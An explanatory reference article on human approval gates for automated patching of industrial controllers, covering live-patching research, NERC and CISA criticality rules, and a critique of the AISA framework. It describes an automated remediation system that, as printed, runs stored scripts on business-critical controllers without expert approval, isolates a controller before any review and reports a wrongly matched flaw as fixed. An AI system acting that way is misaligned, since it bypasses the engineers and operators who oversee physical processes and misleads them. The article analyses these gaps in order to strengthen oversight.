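# Human approval of automated security fixes for business-critical industrial controllers

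## Why is patching an industrial controller different from patching an office computer?

An industrial controller is a small computer that runs a physical process, such as the pumps in a waterworks or the switches in an electricity substation. Its software has security flaws, as all software does, but a fix that is routine on an office laptop can interrupt the physical process when applied to a controller. Some programs can now find a flaw, write a plan to fix it and carry the plan out. An approval gate makes that plan wait until an authorised person accepts it. Operators place these gates mainly in front of business-critical controllers, whose failure would stop production or an essential service. Whether a gate makes a plant safer depends on how often the automated plans are wrong, how often the reviewer notices, and what an attacker can do during the wait.

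### A controller in a substation

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. In a substation that feeds a town, for example, a controller called a remote terminal unit is wired to the circuit breakers and to instruments that measure voltage and current. In a factory, a programmable logic controller (PLC) would usually do the same job. The controller runs in a loop, reading the instruments, comparing the readings with its program and sending commands to the breakers. Such loops take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes per cycle, according to the standard US government reference, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023).

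Operators at a distant control centre monitor this substation and many others through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that polls each controller every few seconds and sends back the operators' commands. The substation also has protective relays, which automatically trip a breaker when the current goes outside set limits. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites have a more elaborate safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Engineers often keep this system independent of the ordinary controllers so that a fault in one does not disable the other. The substation's relays do a comparable job, though they are not a safety instrumented system in the strict sense.

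Stouffer and colleagues describe how a communication failure in equipment like this can spread. In their example, the microwave link of a transmission SCADA system fails, and operators lose monitoring and control. A large generating unit then goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance cascades into blackouts over a wide area.

Suppose a researcher finds a vulnerability in the substation's controller, a flaw that an attacker could use to crash the device or take it over. The flaw gets a CVE identifier, its number in the public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. It usually also gets a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. The utility can't tell from either one what to do. Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025) point out in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* that a CVE entry identifies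 and describes a flaw but gives no direct guidance on the remedy. The utility has to get that from the manufacturer's advisory. Parsons warns in *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems* that ranking patches by CVSS alone can cause downtime or safety risks for very little gain in security.

Two kinds of software run on the controller. The control program belongs to the utility and holds the logic for this site, such as when each breaker may close. The firmware is the manufacturer's built-in software, which runs the control program. The fix for a firmware flaw is normally a new firmware version. A remediation plan is the ordered list of steps for moving the device to that version, such as isolate, update, restart and verify.

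### The conventional update, step by step

On an office network, a server pushes out the patch and the machines reboot overnight. OT owners cannot do this, according to Stouffer and colleagues, because both the vendor and the user need to test an update thoroughly, the owner has to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead, and some systems need revalidation afterwards. OT equipment also stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five for IT, so the manufacturer may have stopped issuing patches. On who has authority over patching, they say only that "knowledgeable OT personnel" should determine when and how to deploy. The division of duties below is typical for a utility, though titles vary widely.

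1. Inventory match. An OT security analyst compares the models and versions in the advisory with what actually stands in the substation, and can usually do so on their own authority. Many owners lack a complete inventory. Huff and colleagues found that 74% of the advisories they studied came as web pages, which makes automatic matching hard. The vendor's information can also be wrong: Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Save the Bruised Striver*, tested a Rockwell controller whose release notes listed a flaw in firmware 20.018, and found that this version had already fixed it.

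2. Vendor compatibility check. The control engineer asks whether the manufacturer has tested this patch on this hardware with the surrounding software. Security notes from LMU (2026) add a check on the support agreement. A vendor that refuses to support the new combination has something close to a veto.

3. Bench test. An engineer loads the new firmware onto a spare controller and runs the substation's own control program on it. A patch can remove a vulnerability and still create a greater production or safety risk, Stouffer and colleagues warn, for example because the control program loses a function. The bench may not show this, since it seldom reproduces every relay and radio link at the real site. The engineer responsible for the control system signs off the result.

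4. Backup. The same engineer saves the old firmware, the control program and the settings. The danger is a stale copy: a technician changed a setting on site last spring and nobody stored it centrally.

5. Maintenance window. Here the decision passes from engineering to operations. The control room has to agree to a time, possibly months away, when other equipment can carry the load. It can also withdraw its consent if a storm or a fault elsewhere changes the picture.

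6. Installation. A technician starts the transfer once the control room gives the word. The conventional method erases the device's flash memory and writes the new firmware in its place, and a power cut halfway through can leave the device unable to start at all. Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues (2026), in *Patchlings*, describe this problem in car electronics. Keeping two copies of the firmware helps, they write, but such schemes either leave some of the risk or add significantly to the hardware cost.

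7. Restart. The controller stops controlling, loads the new firmware and, if all goes well, resumes. The control room authorises this together with the installation.

8. Functional test. Technician and control room check that every measurement arrives and that the breakers obey. A fault that appears only under heavy load can slip through. Operations then accepts the device back into service.

9. Rollback. If the test fails, whoever runs the outage orders the old version back. That means a second installation and a second restart, with the same dangers as the first, and it restores the vulnerability too. Some devices refuse older firmware, which is worth knowing before the window opens.

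### Why the restart matters

A PLC repeats a scan cycle in which it reads the inputs, runs the control program and writes the outputs. According to Zhou and colleagues, one cycle takes hundreds to thousands of microseconds. A watchdog timer stops the processor if a cycle overruns a limit, typically tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The design therefore tolerates a pause of some milliseconds, but a restart takes far longer. During a restart, the PLC does not read the sensors or respond to the control centre, and its outputs freeze or fall back to a default, depending on the device. At the substation, the breakers would probably stay where they are and the relays would keep protecting the lines, but the control room could not monitor the site or switch anything there.

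Zhou and colleagues measured how a stopped controller affects the equipment around it. They attacked an unpatched controller on a gas pipeline test-bed three times, and it crashed each time. After the first crash, the SCADA server kept writing the last pressure reading into its database until repeated attempts to reconnect failed and it raised an alarm. A valve closed by itself. Over roughly 15 minutes of disruption, gas delivery fell by about a third. The steepest drop in flow came from the shortest closure, of 5 minutes and 7 seconds, because the compressor was off at the time.

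These were crashes, and operators can prepare for a planned restart. Still, the compressor result is a good reason to let operations staff choose when to restart. An outage that is harmless at ten o'clock may be harmful at eleven, even if it lasts the same time, and a vulnerability database has no information about compressors to help choose between them.

### Patching without a restart

*ICSPatch* (Rajput, Doumanidis and Maniatakos, 2023) avoids the restart by repairing the control program in the controller's working memory while the process runs. It starts from an input known to trigger the flaw. It takes a snapshot of a spare controller's memory with that input loaded, then replays the program in a simulator and records how values move between instructions and memory locations. When the replay reaches a forbidden read or write, ICSPatch traces the record back to the place where the bad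 value left the control program. For most flaws, it then inserts a 64-byte patch there that caps the value. The delicate step, redirecting the running program to the patch, took less than half a microsecond.

The team wrote 24 deliberately flawed control programs for five kinds of plant, and ICSPatch located and patched the flaw in every one. In the four programs for a smart grid, the patch added about 1 to 3 microseconds to each run. The team also connected a real controller to a simulated desalination plant. An attack crashed the unpatched controller and fresh water output fell, but output did not change when the patch was in place.

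ICSPatch could not verify that a patch was correct. It checked for endless loops and for writes to the wrong part of memory, but for most memory flaws a person had to supply the limit. Rajput and colleagues leave the final judgment to process engineers working on a development controller. Their review matters because a patch that capped a value at 100 would pass every memory check, but would be wrong if the plant sometimes needed to set that value at 120.

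Researchers had already patched firmware on running devices before ICSPatch did the same for control programs, and later systems also patch firmware. RLPatch, the system in Zhou and colleagues' pipeline study, repaired 20 real flaws in three Rockwell controllers, and the patched pipeline then withstood the same three attacks without losing delivery. But RLPatch has considerable drawbacks. Engineers must first build an update handler into the firmware offline, the patches travel through a hardware debug port that an attacker could also use, and the necessary reverse engineering voids the warranty. *AutoPatch* (2024) automatically generates live patches from the manufacturer's official ones, but it also needs hooks in the firmware in advance.

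Zhou, Hu and colleagues' *Dynamic Vulnerability Patching for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems Using Stack Frame Reconstruction* (2025) presents StackPatch, a system that fixed 102 of 107 known flaws in small real-time operating systems and software libraries without downtime. StackPatch also repaired one flaw in a software-based PLC on a development board. MITRE's US patent *Systems and methods for real-time binary analysis with hot patching* (2025) covers generating, testing and installing patches on a running PLC. Smart grids are among the stated uses of MITRE's *LATCH*, a technology of the same kind.

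The newest of these systems, Patchlings, is for cars. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why safety-critical industries have held back from live patching. Earlier live patches still need validation that can take months, much like an ordinary update, and they are stored in volatile memory, so they are lost when the power fails. Patchlings stores its patches in flash. It also confines each patch to named tasks and counts its running time against a reserved allowance, which reduces what engineers have to recheck. Liu and colleagues believe the approach would also work in industrial control, but they could not evaluate it there because many of the platforms are closed. For now, a utility should expect new firmware for an ordinary substation controller to require a restart.

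### Remedies short of new firmware

It is often better to try a compensating control, a protection that stands in for a patch, before installing new firmware. Manufacturers' advisories should suggest one, but few do. Huff and colleagues examined the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used, and found specific alternatives to patching for only 13% of the entries. They then derived remedies for 198 flaws from the way each exploit works. The most common remedy was network segmentation, which limits the machines that can reach a device.

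The table ranks the main remedies for the substation controller, roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Remedy | How to undo it | Effect on the process |
|---|---|---|
| More logging on the network | Switch it off | Almost none if the monitor only listens |
| More logging on the controller | Restore the old setting | Takes up scarce memory and may slow the device |
| Firewall rule | Delete the rule | None if correct; a wrong rule blocks readings or commands |
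| Isolation from the network | Reconnect | Local control continues, but the control centre loses sight and command |
| Disabling a service on the controller | Restore the setting, sometimes with a restart | Small, unless an engineer or another device relied on the service |
| Live patch in memory | Remove the patch or restart | Microseconds per cycle; a wrong limit alters the control itself |
| New firmware | Reinstall the old version and restart again | Planned outage, with some risk that the device fails to start |

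An action that is easy to reverse can still have a large effect on the physical process, and isolating a device from the network is the clearest example. In an office, disconnecting a suspect laptop is the standard precaution, and one person loses an afternoon of work. The substation controller can be reconnected just as quickly, but until then the control room cannot see what is happening at the substation. The blackout in Stouffer and colleagues' example begins this way, and reconnecting the cable does not undo whatever happened on the grid in the meantime. A planning program trained on office networks could easily treat isolation as the safe choice.

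Parsons describes the decision as weighing engineering impact, including downtime and failed deployments, against the chance that an attacker gets in and exploits the flaw. Stouffer and colleagues set a firmer limit: "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." To choose a row in the table, someone also has to know what the controller is doing this week.

### What automation changes

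Software can now do much of this work. StackPatch located the vulnerable code, generated a patch and verified it offline within ten minutes in more than 90% of 102 cases. ICSPatch usually took about a quarter of a second to install a finished patch on a running controller. Adding a firewall rule is simpler than generating or installing a patch.

In the conventional procedure, the people who did the work could also stop it. The engineer who ran the bench test could refuse to sign it, and the control room could refuse the outage. A program that finds the flaw, plans the fix and applies it bypasses these approvals unless someone has designed it to stop for them. Where the law does not already settle the matter, the substation's owner has to decide who authorises the plan and whether that has to be a person.

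## How does an automated system decide when to ask an expert?

*Autonomous AI-based Cybersecurity Framework for Critical Infrastructure* (Paulraj, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2025) describes AISA (Autonomous AI-based Security Architecture), a system that finds and fixes flaws in controllers. AISA repairs ordinary systems by itself, but if the asset is business-critical, it sends the plan to a subject-matter expert for approval. The published algorithm breaks this rule in one common case, and the worked example contains an error that the expert should have caught.

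### From training to an approved plan

AISA has a setup stage, numbered 0, and four execution stages. In Stage 0, it learns which fixes go with which flaws. Its training data includes records of past attacks, threat reports, vulnerability scanner output and the results of earlier repairs. AISA uses this data to build a remediation table by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a numerical reward for each and gradually chooses high-scoring actions more often. It tries these actions on historical data and in simulations. An action gets a higher reward if it removes the threat without interrupting service, breaking a compliance rule or causing side effects. Experts write the rules and constraints and can override the reward.

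Paulraj and colleagues give no formula for the reward, although the formula matters a great deal for a controller. Suppose one remedy always removes the flaw but cuts the power once in 200 attempts, while another never cuts the power but fails to remove the flaw one time in ten. If removing the flaw earns 1 point and an outage deducts C points, the first remedy averages 1 − C/200 and the second 0.9. The table will rank the first remedy higher whenever an outage deducts fewer than 20 points. The first remedy will also rank higher if the simulation leaves out the equipment that depends on the controller, because the outage will then never appear in the simulation.

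The paper reports that AISA trained on five years of attacks on industrial equipment and learned remedies for more than 3,000 CVEs. The paper then follows one of these, CVE-2024-21302, through the execution stages.

In stage 1, monitoring, a scanner sorts threats into low, medium and high risk according to how sensitive the asset is, how exposed it is and how abnormal its behaviour looks. In the example, the scanner detects unusual outbound traffic from a SCADA controller in a power-grid substation. The controller runs firmware version X.0.2, which AISA matches to CVE-2024-21302 and treats as a remote code execution flaw, one that would let an attacker run commands on the device over a network. AISA rates the risk as high, immediately adds a firewall rule that cuts the controller off from internet-facing interfaces, and then puts the case in a queue.

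In Stage 2, AISA computes an impact score from the CVSS severity, the asset's criticality, its exposure, any known exploitation and a dependency graph, a map of the systems that rely on the device. Here, the controller manages several substations, other systems need its data and attackers are already using the flaw, so the case scores 0.97 and goes to the top of the queue.

Without a formula or weights, nobody can recompute the 0.97. In Paulraj and colleagues' table of ten sample threats, the impact score equals the CVSS score in every row, although they present the score as a better guide to business risk than a static severity rating. The score only sets the order of the queue, so a controller that scored 0.60 would wait longer for its fix and could still need an expert's approval.

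In Stage 3, AISA looks up the flaw in the remediation table and decides whether to ask an expert based on business criticality, system sensitivity and policy thresholds. A policy threshold is a preset rule or score that determines whether a plan runs automatically or goes to a reviewer. Paulraj and colleagues set no values and give no rule for combining the inputs. They specify an outcome only for business-critical systems, whose plans go to an expert through a web portal. It is unclear what happens to a device that is sensitive but not business-critical. The controller on a chlorine dosing pump might be one, if the waterworks could manage without the pump for a day but a wrong dose would be dangerous. Other designs decide by the type of action. *AgenticVM* (2026), for example, requires human approval for destructive actions.

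The substation controller is business-critical, so AISA submits its plan to isolate the controller from the network, upgrade the firmware to version X.1.3 and restart. The expert approves the plan after checking that the new firmware is compatible with the SCADA environment and that the work will not disrupt power delivery. In a conventional update, the control engineer usually checks compatibility and the control room checks for disruption, but here one person does both.

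In Stage 4, AISA writes a script that carries out the three steps. AISA then notifies the staff, marks the flaw as resolved and files a compliance report. This order is a problem because the expert approved a description of the work before the script existed. Even if the plan to upgrade and then restart is sound, the script can restart too early or address the wrong device. The script is written in PowerShell, Microsoft's language for administering Windows machines, which most controllers cannot run. It would presumably run on a Windows workstation connected to the controller, and a reviewer would want to know which one.

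### Testing Algorithm 1

The paper sets out Stage 4 as Algorithm 1. In plain pseudocode, it does this:

```
For a vulnerability V:
  If a stored script for V exists:
      run it
  Otherwise:
      study V, earlier fixes and the system's settings
      write a new script
      check the script against the security policies
      If V affects a critical application:
          send the script to an expert
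          wait for approval
      run the script
```

Working through the possible cases by hand takes a few minutes and turns up several gaps.

| Case | What Algorithm 1 does |
|---|---|
| Stored script, ordinary device | Runs it at once |
| Stored script, business-critical controller | Runs it at once, with no expert |
| New script, ordinary device | Checks the policies, then runs it |
| New script, business-critical controller, expert approves | Runs it |
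| Expert refuses | No instruction |
| Expert never answers | Waits for ever |
| New script fails the policy check | No instruction |
| Controller fails to restart afterwards | No instruction |

The most serious gap is in how Algorithm 1 handles stored scripts. It checks criticality only if it finds no stored script, so it asks an expert about a business-critical controller only the first time. Stage 3, by contrast, sends every plan for a business-critical asset to an expert.

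A programmer who implemented Algorithm 1 as printed would build a system that runs stored scripts without asking an expert. Paulraj and colleagues may have intended the stages to run strictly in order, so that an expert has already approved every plan in Stage 3 before Algorithm 1 starts. That reading is reasonable, but it would make Algorithm 1's own approval step odd. They also explain that a stored script runs immediately because it is a rapid and tested response, and they don't mention an earlier approval.

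The gap would also widen with use. If AISA stores each script that works, the first approval would cover every controller with the same flaw. The second substation might have an older radio link or a different control program, and nobody would check for these differences, even though the script had been tested only at the first site.

Refusal is less dangerous but still a problem. The last line of the printed algorithm runs a script that has approval "if needed", so a refused script should not run. AISA then stops, without looking for another remedy, recording the expert's reason or putting a compensating control in place. An expert who is away has the same effect, except that the case stays open and everyone may assume that somebody is dealing with it.

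### Isolation before approval

AISA cut the substation controller off from the internet in Stage 1. It did not discover that other systems depended on the controller's data until Stage 2, and the expert saw nothing until Stage 3.

The harm from blocking internet traffic to the controller depends on how the substation is connected. If the control centre polls the controller over a private line, the block does no harm, and the controller should probably never have been reachable from the internet. If the polls travel through the same interface as the internet traffic, for instance over a mobile network, the rule stops the control room from monitoring the controller. SANS, a security training organisation, warns that indiscriminate isolation and automated shutdowns can halt production in industrial plants and could damage equipment.

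There is still a good argument for acting first. An attacker who controls a substation controller may be able to open its breakers, and adding a firewall rule takes far less time than finding an expert at three in the morning. *Orchestrated Vulnerability Management for Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) describes a system that makes a similar choice, automatically isolating a device in the highest risk band but leaving the patch to a person. But the need for speed does not explain why AISA adds the rule before consulting the dependency graph, because the graph describes the plant and could be ready before any attack. The control room could also decide in advance which connections the software may cut without asking.

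### The wrong vulnerability

CVE-2024-21302 is a real identifier, but its public record does not fit the example. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Kernel Mode Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2024) describes a Windows flaw that lets an attacker who already has administrator rights replace current system files with outdated ones, reintroducing flaws that Microsoft had fixed. The CVE record of the same title, hosted by MITRE, lists only Microsoft products.

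| | AISA's example | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Product | SCADA controller, firmware X.0.2 | Windows 10, Windows 11 and Windows Server |
| Type of flaw | Remote code execution | Elevation of privilege |
| What an attacker needs | Network access, no account | Local access with administrator rights |
| CVSS base score | 10.0 | 6.7 (medium) |
| Exploitation | Active, in targeted attacks | None known in August 2024 |
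| Fix | Firmware X.1.3 and a restart | Windows updates and a policy that blocks old system files |

Some industrial devices run Windows, and Microsoft's list of affected versions includes editions of Windows 10 IoT Enterprise, which manufacturers build into equipment. If the substation controller ran one of these editions, it could have the flaw, but the score, the type of flaw and the firmware fix would still be wrong.

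Paulraj and colleagues may also have just needed a number for an illustration, since the firmware versions are obviously placeholders. That would be a small slip in a paper about architecture. But they also write that AISA learned this flaw's remedy from successful past repairs in five years of training data. Microsoft published the flaw in August 2024, less than a year before their paper appeared, and no successful repair of it can have involved SCADA firmware. A real system could make the same mistake, because matching advisories to devices automatically is hard.

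A reviewer's job is to catch this kind of mismatch. The public record takes a minute to open and has "Windows" in its title. The gap between 10.0 and 6.7 should also have raised suspicion, as should the claim of active exploitation. In August 2024, Microsoft knew of no exploitation attempts and rated exploitation as less likely, although a researcher had just presented the flaw at the Black Hat security conference. CISA's assessment that month, included in MITRE's record, listed exploitation as "none".

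The expert in the example makes neither comparison. If firmware X.1.3 is compatible and the restart leaves the power on, the plan passes both of the expert's checks even though it fixes the wrong thing. AISA then marks the flaw as resolved, while any Windows machines in the substation remain vulnerable.

The plan also doesn't explain the outbound traffic that started the case. An attacker needs administrator rights to exploit this flaw, so an outsider cannot have used it to get in initially. The reviewer should have asked what the controller was sending and to whom. If someone had already taken over the controller, the restart might wipe the evidence from its memory.

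The real fix would have given the expert the harder decision of whether extra security on a SCADA server is worth giving up the usual rollback. Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) describes an optional policy that, once administrators apply it, is locked into the machine's startup firmware. If someone later returns the machine to an earlier state without the policy, it will not start, and even reformatting the disk does not remove the lock. Microsoft has since added a milder protection that is on by default and works without this lock.

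### Where the results come from

Paulraj and colleagues report breach containment in under 15 minutes instead of 280 days, 98% fewer false positives, and half a day of downtime per attack instead of 21 days. They describe the training as part of an implementation at a critical infrastructure site but report no measurements from that site, and their results table is titled "Sample Results Projection".

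The projections use three public datasets from the data-sharing website Kaggle. At least two contain invented records. Incribo's *Cyber Security Attacks* has 40,000 rows of synthetic network events. It is described as a realistic picture of "travel history", which seems to be text left over from another product. Its 25 columns cover details such as addresses, ports and attack types, but none records a patch or a review. Another dataset covers ransomware in healthcare. Degele and Abusaqer (2025), in *Analyzing Ransomware Incidents in Healthcare*, describe it as 5,000 synthetic records from hospitals, clinics and similar organisations. They tried to predict from the other columns which victims had paid the ransom, and their model was right 49% of the time, about the same as chance. They suspect that outside factors such as insurance drive the decision, but the program that generated the data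 may simply have filled in that column at random.

The savings are assumptions too. Paulraj and colleagues assume that recovery costs 10% of revenue with traditional methods and half that with automation. They also assume 60% less recovery time and 50% better detection. Because the calculation assumes faster recovery, it can't show whether AISA is faster, which someone would have to test by running it.

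Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Containment takes under 15 minutes in the text but 0.25 days, or six hours, in the table. Someone probably entered a quarter of an hour in a column of days. The table shows false positives falling from 30 to 2, a drop of 93% rather than 98%, and breaches falling from 10 to 1, a drop of 90% rather than 85%.

The 280-day baseline is the average time to identify and contain a data breach in IBM's survey of 524 breaches across 17 industries (Zorabedian, 2020, *What's new in the 2020 cost of a data breach report*). IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2020* (2020) splits it into 207 days to identify the breach and 73 to contain it, so AISA's 15 minutes should be compared with 73 days at most. The averages have since fallen to 183 days to identify and 64 to contain, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Even the corrected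 baseline measures how long companies take to contain data breaches, which has little to do with how long a utility takes to update a controller.

None of this measures the approval gate's delay or its catch rate. Gate delay is the time that human review adds beyond testing and the wait for a maintenance window. In AISA's table, patching time falls from four weeks to half a week, but the table doesn't give the expert's share of that half-week. The catch rate is the share of harmful plans that a reviewer stops or corrects. Measuring it would require giving experts plans with known faults and counting how many faults they find. The table does list human involvement in remediation, which falls from 100% to 25%, and, in another row, manual intervention in threat response at 15%. Neither figure has a derivation, and even a correct one would show only how often AISA involves a person, not whether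 that involvement improves the result.

### A corrected procedure

The procedure below is original to this reference, and nobody has tested it in a plant. As in AISA, software handles ordinary devices and an expert decides about business-critical ones. The procedure also fills the gaps in AISA described above.

The system first looks up the device's criticality, the systems that depend on it, and the emergency actions the control room has approved for it. If the device's criticality or dependencies are unknown, the system treats the device as business-critical. If the control room has approved no emergency actions for the device, the system takes none without asking.

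2. CONTAIN, only if there are signs of an attack.
   An approved action fits: apply it and alert the control room.
   None fits: call the control room. The operator on duty decides.

3. MATCH the flaw to the device.
   The public record or the manufacturer's advisory must list
   this product and version.
   No match: send the case to an analyst. Stop.

4. PREPARE a stored script or a new one, plus a script to undo it.
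   Check both against the security policies and test them on a spare
   device.
   Either fails: send the case to an analyst. Stop.

5. ROUTE the plan.
   Business-critical device, or plan above the policy threshold: step 6.
   Otherwise: step 7.

6. ASK the reviewer. Send the exact scripts, the test results and the
   findings from steps 1 to 3. Set a deadline.
   Approved: lock the scripts. Go to step 7.
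   Changed:  go back to step 4.
   Refused:  record the reason, agree a compensating control with the
             control room, set a date to look again. Stop.
   Silence:  do not run. Ask a named deputy, with a new deadline.
             Still silence: alert the manager responsible for the device,
             then proceed as for a refusal.

7. RUN the script.
   Business-critical device: wait for the maintenance window and the
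   control room's go-ahead. If the scripts or the device have changed
   since approval, go back to step 6.
   Test the device afterwards.
   Test fails: undo the change, tell the control room and the reviewer.
   Stop.

8. CLOSE the case when the test passes and a new check confirms that
   the flaw has gone.
```

Stored scripts get no special treatment after step 4. This takes time, and a utility with 50 identical controllers would not want 50 separate reviews. One approval can reasonably cover a batch if the reviewer sees a list of the devices and can remove individual devices from it.

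An expert's silence doesn't show whether the firmware is compatible, which is a reason to treat it as a refusal. Experts are also most likely to be unavailable during a storm or a major fault, when restarting a controller would do the most damage. The rule is still debatable because the flaw stays open while nobody answers, and a company could instead let a plan run automatically after, say, 48 hours. A compensating control is a better way to limit the risk during the wait, if the device has one that the control room finds acceptable.

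Emergency containment in step 2 may be needed within minutes, so the control room instead gives permission in advance for each device. It would normally limit that permission to actions that keep its own link to the controller working. Cutting that link requires a decision from the operator on duty, who, unlike the firmware expert, is there at night.

In AISA's substation example, step 1 would show that other systems rely on the controller. If the control centre had its own line, the rule blocking internet access would probably be on the approved list, and the software would apply it immediately. Step 3 would then stop the firmware plan, because the record for CVE-2024-21302 lists only Windows products. An analyst would receive the case and the unexplained traffic, and the expert would never see a plan to install X.1.3.

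The procedure still relies on someone having rated the device correctly. If a utility has rated a vital controller too low, step 5 can send the plan straight to step 7, and the script runs without a reviewer, a maintenance window or the control room's consent.

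## What makes a controller business-critical, and where is the threshold set?

A criticality rating records how much harm follows if a device stops or misbehaves. A small group usually sets it in a meeting, with someone from operations, a control engineer, a safety specialist and, ideally, the technician who knows how the devices are wired. For each device, they agree on the worst realistic effect of a failure on people's safety, the service and production.

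A typical plant scores each kind of harm from 1 to 5 and uses the highest score, because an average can hide a danger. For example, the chlorine dosing controller at a waterworks might score 1 for production, 2 for service and 5 for safety, which gives an ordinary-looking average of 2.7.

The group then adjusts the score for dependence, redundancy and recovery time. At the substation, the control centre depends on the controller's readings, no standby can take over, and a replacement can't be used until someone loads the site's settings, which might take a day. These factors raise the score, and the utility classes the controller as business-critical.

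A standby controller protects against a burnt-out power supply, but it may not protect against a bad update because it normally runs the same firmware as its partner. If a plan updates both at once and the new version has a fault, both fail together. A pair should count as redundant only if the plan changes one controller, tests it under load, and then changes the other.

### The power grid's ratings

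The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory reliability standards for the grid, rates computer systems by the harm their loss or misuse would do to the bulk power system, the interconnected high-voltage network. Its standard CIP-002 sorts them into high, medium and low impact. Only systems at certain control centres can be high impact. Systems at the largest power stations and at major substations are medium, and the remaining systems within the standard's scope are low.

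The rating of many substations depends on a points total for their lines. Each line of 200 to 299 kilovolts counts for 700 points, and each line of 300 to 499 kilovolts counts for 1,300. A substation is medium impact if it has more than 3,000 points and connects to at least three others. Three 345-kilovolt lines to three different substations total 3,900 points, so the controllers there are medium impact. Four 230-kilovolt lines total only 2,800, so the controllers there are low impact unless another criterion applies.

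The substation that feeds a town probably has no lines of 200 kilovolts or more, so it scores zero under NERC's standard. Its controller would be rated low impact or fall outside the standard, although the utility's own scale puts it in the top class because the town would lose power without it. Both ratings are right about the harm they cover. But a utility that used NERC's ratings to decide which fixes need human approval would let software restart this controller without asking anyone.

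NERC also treats redundancy differently. A device is in scope if its failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes, and owners may not discount that effect because they have a standby. This is the more cautious choice for cyberattacks and faulty updates, which can hit both the device and its standby.

### How urgent is the fix, and how dangerous?

A criticality rating describes the device, but whether a fix needs human approval should also depend on the planned fix itself. *Risk Tolerance and Response Priority*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two risks that an owner has to balance. Vulnerability risk is the potential cost of an attack on the unfixed system. Change risk is the potential cost of the fix, including testing, deployment and any later problems in production.

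The risk of making a change is small enough to ignore on an office laptop, but on a critical controller it is high, as is the risk of an attack, because a failed update and an attacker can stop the same breakers. Any system that uses criticality both to rank plans and to decide which ones need human approval therefore delays the plans it ranks highest. AISA's impact score, for example, helps put the business-critical controller's plan at the top of the queue, where it waits for an expert while less urgent plans run.

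Waiting for approval is sometimes justified, but it becomes a problem when a system combines the urgency of a fix and the danger of applying it into one score. A high score could then mean either that the fix is needed tonight or that it shouldn't be applied without an engineer. For example, a firewall rule against an active attack may be urgent and nearly harmless, while new firmware for an obscure flaw may be dangerous to install and not urgent. The danger of the change should determine who approves it, and the urgency should determine how soon that person has to answer and what protects the device in the meantime.

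### BOD 26-04

The most detailed official rule on urgency is recent. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, is a Binding Operational Directive, a compulsory instruction to US federal civilian agencies. It sets the deadline for fixing a flaw by four questions:

- Is the device publicly exposed, so that untrusted people can reach it over a network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue?
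- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control of the device?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out how exposed its own devices are. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* gives all 16 combinations, which fit into a smaller table.

| In KEV? | Exposed? | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
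|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days + forensic triage | 3 days | 3 days + forensic triage |

A three-day deadline applies when any three of the four answers are serious. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. That may be a long way off for a controller that stays in service for 15 years. Forensic triage means checking for signs that an attacker has already got in. Under the accompanying guidance, agencies collect evidence from memory before they patch, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. AISA's plan for the substation did not include this step.

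Anyone who sets a policy threshold from these deadlines should use the full table. Nozomi Networks, a vendor of industrial security products, summarises the strictest tier in its guide to the directive as KEV flaws that could give an attacker total control. In the full table, however, such a flaw gets 14 days if the device is not exposed and the attack cannot be automated.

The directive covers only the information systems of federal civilian agencies, including those that contractors run for them, and excludes national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. Nozomi Networks reads it as covering OT that is part of an agency's information system. On that reading, the controllers at a dam run by the federal Bureau of Reclamation would presumably be in scope. A town's electric utility would not be, although CISA (2026) recommends the approach to any organisation. Agencies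 must start following the deadlines on 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for certifying cloud services.

Sources disagree about whether federal agencies can meet CISA's patching deadlines. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that the deadlines count calendar days, so a three-day deadline that starts on a Friday runs out over the weekend or on Monday. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". But AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports that Chris Butera of CISA expects agencies to meet the three-day deadline. It also reports CISA's finding that only 1% of agencies' vulnerabilities needed a fix that fast, while more than 60% could wait for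 the next upgrade.

Butera's figures are less reassuring for a controller in the 1% than for an agency's computers as a whole. None of the four questions covers what breaks if the update fails or what the device does. A safety controller and a screen showing the cafeteria menu therefore get the same deadline if they share a flaw and are equally exposed. Claroty, another industrial security vendor, points out that OT seldom has routine maintenance windows for security updates, and that many manufacturers require control systems to stay at particular patch levels. An agency that has severe difficulty with a patch is supposed to contact CISA. Wiley Rein adds that the directive does not address flaws that have no patch.

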